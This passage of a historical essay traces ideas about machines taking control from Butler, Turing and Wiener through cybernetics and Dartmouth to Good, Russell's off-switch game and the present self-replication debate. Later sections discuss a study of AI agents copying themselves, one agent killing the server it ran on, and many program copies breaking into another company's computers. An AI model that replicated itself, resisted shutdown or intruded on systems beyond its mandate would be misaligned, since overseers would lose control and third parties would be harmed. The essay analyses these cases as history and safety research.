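| John W. Campbell, "The Machine" (1935) | The people of a distant planet build a thinking machine and set it to make better versions of itself. | The intelligence explosion |

Forster acknowledged Butler's influence, so that link is documented. Campbell's story about a machine that keeps improving itself dates from 1935, more than twenty years before Good's lecture at IBM. Whether or not Good knew the story, the idea predates cybernetics.

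### What Turing and Wiener took from Butler

Turing's mother recalled that he was fond of Samuel Butler's *Erewhon* in his late teens, and he listed its chapters on machines among the references to his 1950 paper on whether machines can think. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), a talk for a BBC discussion programme made in Manchester, Turing imagined machines that never died and sharpened their wits by talking to one another. He expected them eventually to take control, as Butler had described. In another broadcast that year, he considered keeping machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments", but thought people should still feel humbled.

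Scholars disagree about how seriously Turing meant this. Jack Copeland, who edited Turing's papers, called it "comic-strip stuff", while others have read it as satire aimed at intellectuals who thought no machine could do their jobs. Either way, Turing named a Victorian novel as his source.

Wiener brought up Butler twice in his 1960 article, at the start and when he compared machines to slaves. He argued that the machines of Butler's day had only supplied power, whereas newer ones also did some thinking and communicating, so Butler's catastrophe was coming "nearer and nearer". According to Pessimists Archive, some newspapers called Wiener a new and better-educated Butler.

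Turing and Wiener discussed cybernetics in England in 1947, so they could have influenced each other. But a common source, Butler, explains the similarity just as well, at least for the general picture of machines taking over. Wiener's worry about the purposes given to machines isn't in Butler. For that he drew on stories about wishes and on Arthur Samuel's checkers program.

### Why McCarthy wanted a new name

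John McCarthy, a mathematician at Dartmouth College, introduced the term "artificial intelligence" in a 1955 proposal for a research project the following summer. He later wrote, in a review of the essay collection *The Question of Artificial Intelligence*, that he chose the term partly "to escape association with 'cybernetics'". He thought its concentration on analog feedback was a mistake, and he wanted to avoid having to either accept Wiener as a guru or argue with him.

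The technical disagreement was real. In an analog machine such as Ashby's Homeostat, continuously varying currents stand for quantities and push one another towards a balance, whereas McCarthy wanted to program digital computers. The most impressive program at Dartmouth, the Logic Theorist by Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw, treated a proof as a path through a branching tree of possible steps and used rules of thumb to cut off branches that looked unpromising.

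McCarthy gave another reason in his memoir *The Dartmouth Conference* (1987). He and Claude Shannon had been collecting papers for a book, which they called *Automata Studies* because Shannon wanted a modest title that didn't suggest machine intelligence. McCarthy found many of the papers pedestrian, so when he named the summer project he wanted to "nail the flag to the mast" and state its aim openly.

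The two reasons are compatible, but McCarthy wrote them down about thirty years later, in a memoir that he said relied on memory, not documents. He remembered asking the Rockefeller Foundation for $15,000, whereas the Rockefeller Archive Center puts his request at $13,500. That mistake doesn't mean he was wrong about his motives, but it is a reason to look also at what people wrote in the 1950s. Those writings show a less complete break with cybernetics.

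### What *Automata Studies* shared with cybernetics

*Automata Studies* came out in 1956, the same year as the Dartmouth project. It included von Neumann's paper on building a reliable machine from unreliable parts and Ashby's on the intelligence amplifier. Stephen Kleene wrote about which patterns of input a network of simplified nerve cells can recognise. McCarthy and Marvin Minsky, who would soon found an AI laboratory together at MIT, also contributed papers. Automata were an obvious common subject because the same mathematics could describe a brain, a telephone exchange or a computer.

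The founders of AI had personal links to cybernetics as well. As a student in California, McCarthy attended the Hixon Symposium, where von Neumann gave his lecture on automata. Minsky told McCarthy that neither Wiener nor von Neumann had influenced him, because he disagreed with them, but he acknowledged Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts, who were also cyberneticians and regulars at the Macy meetings.

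Kline (2011), in *Cybernetics, Automata Studies, and the Dartmouth Conference on Artificial Intelligence*, used unpublished archives to study the "complex relationships" between the three fields. The historian Thomas Haigh, in his Communications of the ACM article *Conjoined Twins*, dates their real separation to the 1960s. At first "artificial intelligence" was a brand that covered several existing lines of research. Its leaders then drew firm boundaries that left out some of what they had inherited from cybernetics and automata studies. Newell recalled that researchers on continuous systems ended up in electrical engineering departments, while AI researchers went into computer science.

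Three years before Good's lecture at IBM, the Dartmouth proposal also said that the group would try to find out how to make machines "improve themselves". It treated self-improvement as a research goal, not a danger, so the field of AI began with the idea of a self-improving machine but without the worry about it.

### Money and reputation

The Rockefeller Foundation offered McCarthy $7,500 for five weeks, and its officer hoped he wouldn't find this "overcautious". Much more money came in the 1960s from ARPA, the American military's research agency. J. C. R. Licklider, a psychologist who had spoken at a Macy meeting, had argued that the military was building large command systems without supporting the basic science behind them. ARPA gave him an office and a budget to correct this, and he and his successors counted AI as part of that science. McCarthy thought AI would have grown much more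 slowly if it had needed approval from committees of physicists, biologists and engineers.

Cybernetics had its own supporters in government. According to the critic David Auerbach in *A Coming of (Information) Age Story*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, the CIA was so afraid of falling behind in cybernetics that it created the American Society for Cybernetics in 1964. But Wiener refused funding from the military, the richest sponsor of computer research. A review of Kline's book *The Cybernetics Moment* in Technology and Society stresses how much grants from foundations and the National Science Foundation determined which new disciplines formed.

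Kline gives reasons for the decline besides money. According to Auerbach's summary of *The Cybernetics Moment, or Why We Call Our Age the Information Age*, cybernetics faded because its leading figures died and younger researchers had less sympathy for it. Von Neumann died in 1957, Wiener in 1964 and McCulloch in 1969. The field's reputation also contributed to its decline. Benjamin Peters's review of the book mentions disputes about whether this "glamor science" was more than a collection of new words, and its connection with the fringe around Dianetics, the self-help system that led to Scientology. By the 1970s, cybernetics had lost its standing as a universal science.

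Malapi-Nelson (2015), in *Merging the Natural with the Artificial*, agrees that most explanations of the collapse rely on outside causes such as funding. He looks instead for a philosophical cause in what cyberneticians thought a machine was. Both explanations could be true, since a field with a vague central idea would also have trouble persuading sponsors.

Cybernetic methods outlasted the name "cybernetics". McCulloch and Pitts's 1943 model of nerve cells led to the artificial neural networks of the 1950s, which are ancestors of current AI models. AI researchers cited work on such networks much less in the 1970s and 1980s, when programs that manipulated symbols dominated the field. Auerbach even says that Wiener and his colleagues "got the philosophy right". Present-day AI descends in part from cybernetics, but engineers can use cybernetic techniques without knowing the warnings that some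 of their inventors gave.

### From Good to Bostrom

I. J. Good had close ties to British cybernetics. He and Turing talked about chess-playing machines while working on codes during the war. He later belonged to the Ratio Club, a London dining club where brain scientists, engineers and mathematicians discussed cybernetics from 1949. Ashby and Turing were also members. Vinge, Yudkowsky and Bostrom all cite Good, so he links the club to the current literature on superintelligence.

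It's harder to say which ideas passed along the chain. Good's argument about machines that design better machines doesn't appear in Wiener's work and more closely resembles Turing's 1951 talk and Ashby's amplifier. In his 1965 paper, Good also found it curious that people outside science fiction so seldom mentioned the need to keep such a machine under control. Wiener had published his warning in *Science* only five years earlier. Good may have overlooked it or thought it made a different point, but his remark suggests he was thinking more of science fiction than of Wiener.

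Von Neumann's influence on research into self-reproduction is much clearer. *From Idea to Reality* judges his theory to be far more substantial and influential than what other cyberneticians wrote on the subject around 1960. Arthur Burks, who edited von Neumann's manuscript, taught at the University of Michigan, where Christopher Langton later studied. Langton's loop was a deliberate simplification of von Neumann's design.

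### Stuart Russell's use of Wiener

The best evidence that Wiener influenced present-day AI safety research comes from the work of Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of a standard AI textbook. Russell quotes Wiener's warning about "the purpose put into the machine" in his book *Human Compatible* (2019), and used the phrase as the title of an essay the same year. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a paper he wrote with Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Pieter Abbeel and Anca Dragan, begins by quoting the same warning.

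The 2016 paper turns Wiener's problem into a mathematical game. A person and a robot both try to maximise the same reward, but only the person knows what it is, so the robot has to learn it from what the person does. The machine treats the purpose as something it doesn't yet know, whereas Wiener had required people to state the right purpose at the start.

In *The Off-Switch Game*, the same four researchers used this idea to show why a machine might let people turn it off. Suppose the machine is considering an action whose value to a person is U. It can act, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide. If the person always judges correctly, they will allow the action only when U is positive, so proposing it is worth E[max(U, 0)] on average. This is never less than the value of acting at once, E[U], or of switching off, 0.

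Suppose the machine estimates that an action has a 70% chance of being worth 10 and a 30% chance of being worth −20. If it acts at once, the expected value is 7 − 6 = 1. If it waits, the person blocks the bad case and the expected value is 7, so the machine has a reason to leave the switch alone.

The machine has less reason to wait if the person makes mistakes or if the machine is more certain about the action. If the person decides wrongly a fraction e of the time, whether the action is good or bad, waiting is worth 7 − 13e, which still beats acting as long as e is below about 46%. If the machine is 90% sure that the action is good, acting is worth 7 and waiting is worth 9 − 11e, so it should wait only if the person errs less than about 18% of the time. If the machine is completely certain, it gains nothing by waiting.

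This makes more productive use of Wiener than an epigraph would, but it doesn't show that Russell first became worried because of him. The first edition of Russell's textbook, in 1995, had already raised the question of what would happen if AI succeeded. He seems to have combined his own interest with a problem that Wiener had stated unusually well.

### How the Fudan paper uses von Neumann

Pan and colleagues open the first Fudan paper by recalling that von Neumann asked in the late 1940s whether a machine could replicate itself. The next date they mention is 2017, when the Asilomar AI Principles appeared. They say they took their method mainly from tests by OpenAI and Google, and added more planning steps to the agent program. The experiment doesn't depend on a universal constructor or a tape that the machine both follows and copies, so it would have been the same without the sentence about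 von Neumann.

In their 2026 work on introspection, Zhang and colleagues borrow von Neumann's complexity threshold and his argument about self-description. Without these, they would have had no introspection threshold to propose. This is a clear case of influence, but it doesn't make their conjecture any more likely to be true.

### Rediscovery

Some people who worry about AI discovered Wiener only after reaching similar conclusions. A contributor to an internet forum about AI risk read Wiener's 1960 article and was struck by how much it overlapped with the forum's discussions. The contributor matched its passages about badly chosen purposes with essays by Eliezer Yudkowsky. In one of these, from 2007, a wish-granting device gets someone's mother out of a burning building by blowing the building up.

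One reader was surprised enough by the overlap to point it out, which suggests that the forum's regular members hadn't learned this argument from Wiener, though it doesn't prove that nobody there knew his work. Wiener and Yudkowsky could both draw on the same old stories about genies and wishes, so each could have reached the argument independently.

Another of Wiener's warnings went unpublished for decades, so hardly anybody could have read it while the present debate was taking shape. In 1949 *The New York Times* asked him for an article about the future of machines. According to Pessimists Archive, he wrote in his second draft that machines would do what people ask for, "not what we ought to ask them to do". That's probably the neatest statement of his view. The editor wanted to combine the draft with the first one, Wiener declined, and the newspaper didn't print any of it until 2013.

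Pessimists Archive nonetheless says that Wiener's concerns have "no doubt" influenced those of his successors. That is true of Russell, but it's a poor assumption about everyone else, particularly since the founders of AI set up their field apart from Wiener's. Students who trained in AI departments had little reason to read him.

### Galison, Hayles and Dupuy

Some historians have looked for cybernetics' influence in its picture of people and machines, which could spread even among people who never read Wiener. Peter Galison traces that picture to the Second World War. The Los Angeles Review of Books describes Wiener in a darkened MIT classroom in 1942, using a hand-controlled spotlight to follow another that moved automatically, in a failed attempt to model how a fighter pilot dodges. In Galison's account, the scientists began with a model of the enemy pilot as a calculating opponent, then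 extended it to their own gunner and finally to human beings in general.

This helps explain why Wiener talked so much about games and war. It explains his fear of machines less well, because the machine in his war game belongs to his own side. Andrew Pickering also argues that British cybernetics came more from psychiatry than from weapons. Ashby, for example, worked in mental hospitals.

The literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles argues in *How We Became Posthuman* (1999) that information "lost its body" at the Macy meetings, where participants came to treat it as a pattern that stays the same whatever carries it. The British physicist Donald MacKay had offered a different theory that included a message's effect on the person receiving it, but that effect was much harder to measure. Once people think of a mind as a pattern, they can easily imagine moving it from a brain to a computer, as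 the roboticist Hans Moravec did in 1988.

Hayles's criticism works well against the idea that a person is only information. It is weaker against the claim that an AI model can copy itself, because a file of weights is the same on any disk. But it draws attention to the hardware needed to run the model. Anthropic's researchers had to link 15 television boxes to run one model, and it still ran extremely slowly.

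In *The Mechanization of the Mind* (2000), Jean-Pierre Dupuy argues that cognitive science grew out of cybernetics, though cognitive scientists later disowned it. He thinks the main achievement of cybernetics was to describe the human mind as a machine, not to make machines seem human. If he is right, cybernetics prepared people to accept that a machine could have goals, even in fields where researchers had stopped using the name. McCarthy would have objected to part of this, because he insisted that AI began as a branch of computer science and that most of the Dartmouth group weren't studying human behaviour.

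These accounts of how people's thinking changed are plausible but hard to test, because AI researchers could have got the general idea of minds as machines from cybernetics, from Turing, or from using computers every day.

### Does biological language make software seem alive?

Biological language has been part of computing from the start. In his 1945 report on the design of a computer, von Neumann called its logic elements neurons, its main parts organs and its store a memory. In 1949 Edmund Berkeley published *Giant Brains*, which told readers how to build a thinking machine called Simon out of relays, light bulbs and paper-tape readers. Few people now think of such a device as a brain, but people still talk about computer memory without supposing that computers remember things as humans do.

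Critics of AI have long complained about such words. In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott made fun of colleagues who gave their programs names like UNDERSTAND. He suggested that they call the program G0034 and see whether they could still convince anyone that it understood something. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object more broadly that utopian and catastrophic forecasts both tend to treat AI as a separate species. They argue that it is better to think of AI as a tool that people can and should control.

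The Fudan paper gives them a good example. It warns that AI systems might "form an AI species" and collude against human beings. It also says that one system, by killing the server that ran its model, "terminates its own life". The system shut down a program it needed because it wrongly identified a possible conflict with another program. That bug is worth studying, but it isn't suicide. The systems that succeeded copied some files and started a program after somebody told them to, which they could do without being a species.

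McDermott's test doesn't always make the danger disappear. In the attack on Hugging Face, hundreds of running copies of a program broke into another company's computers, which is alarming even when described without comparing the program to an organism.

Some biological terms have been useful because mathematical models came with them. In 1991 Jeffrey Kephart and Steve White at IBM applied models of epidemics to computer viruses and showed how their spread depends on the balance between the rates of infection and cure. The same reasoning helps to estimate whether quarantining infected television boxes would stop a replicator, because the calculation uses only those rates, whether or not the thing that spreads is alive.

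In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares say that developers grow AI systems rather than craft them. The comparison is helpful because developers set up a training process and don't choose each resulting weight. But it is misleading if it suggests that the process happens by itself. Companies choose the data, the tests and the release date, and a phrase like "the AI evolved" can hide those decisions when someone should be held accountable for them.

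Biological comparisons can also make software seem less dangerous than it is. A young animal has to grow and learn most of what its parents knew, but a copied model has everything the original learned in training and can start work as soon as somebody loads it. AI systems could therefore spread much faster than animals multiply, if enough suitable computers were available.
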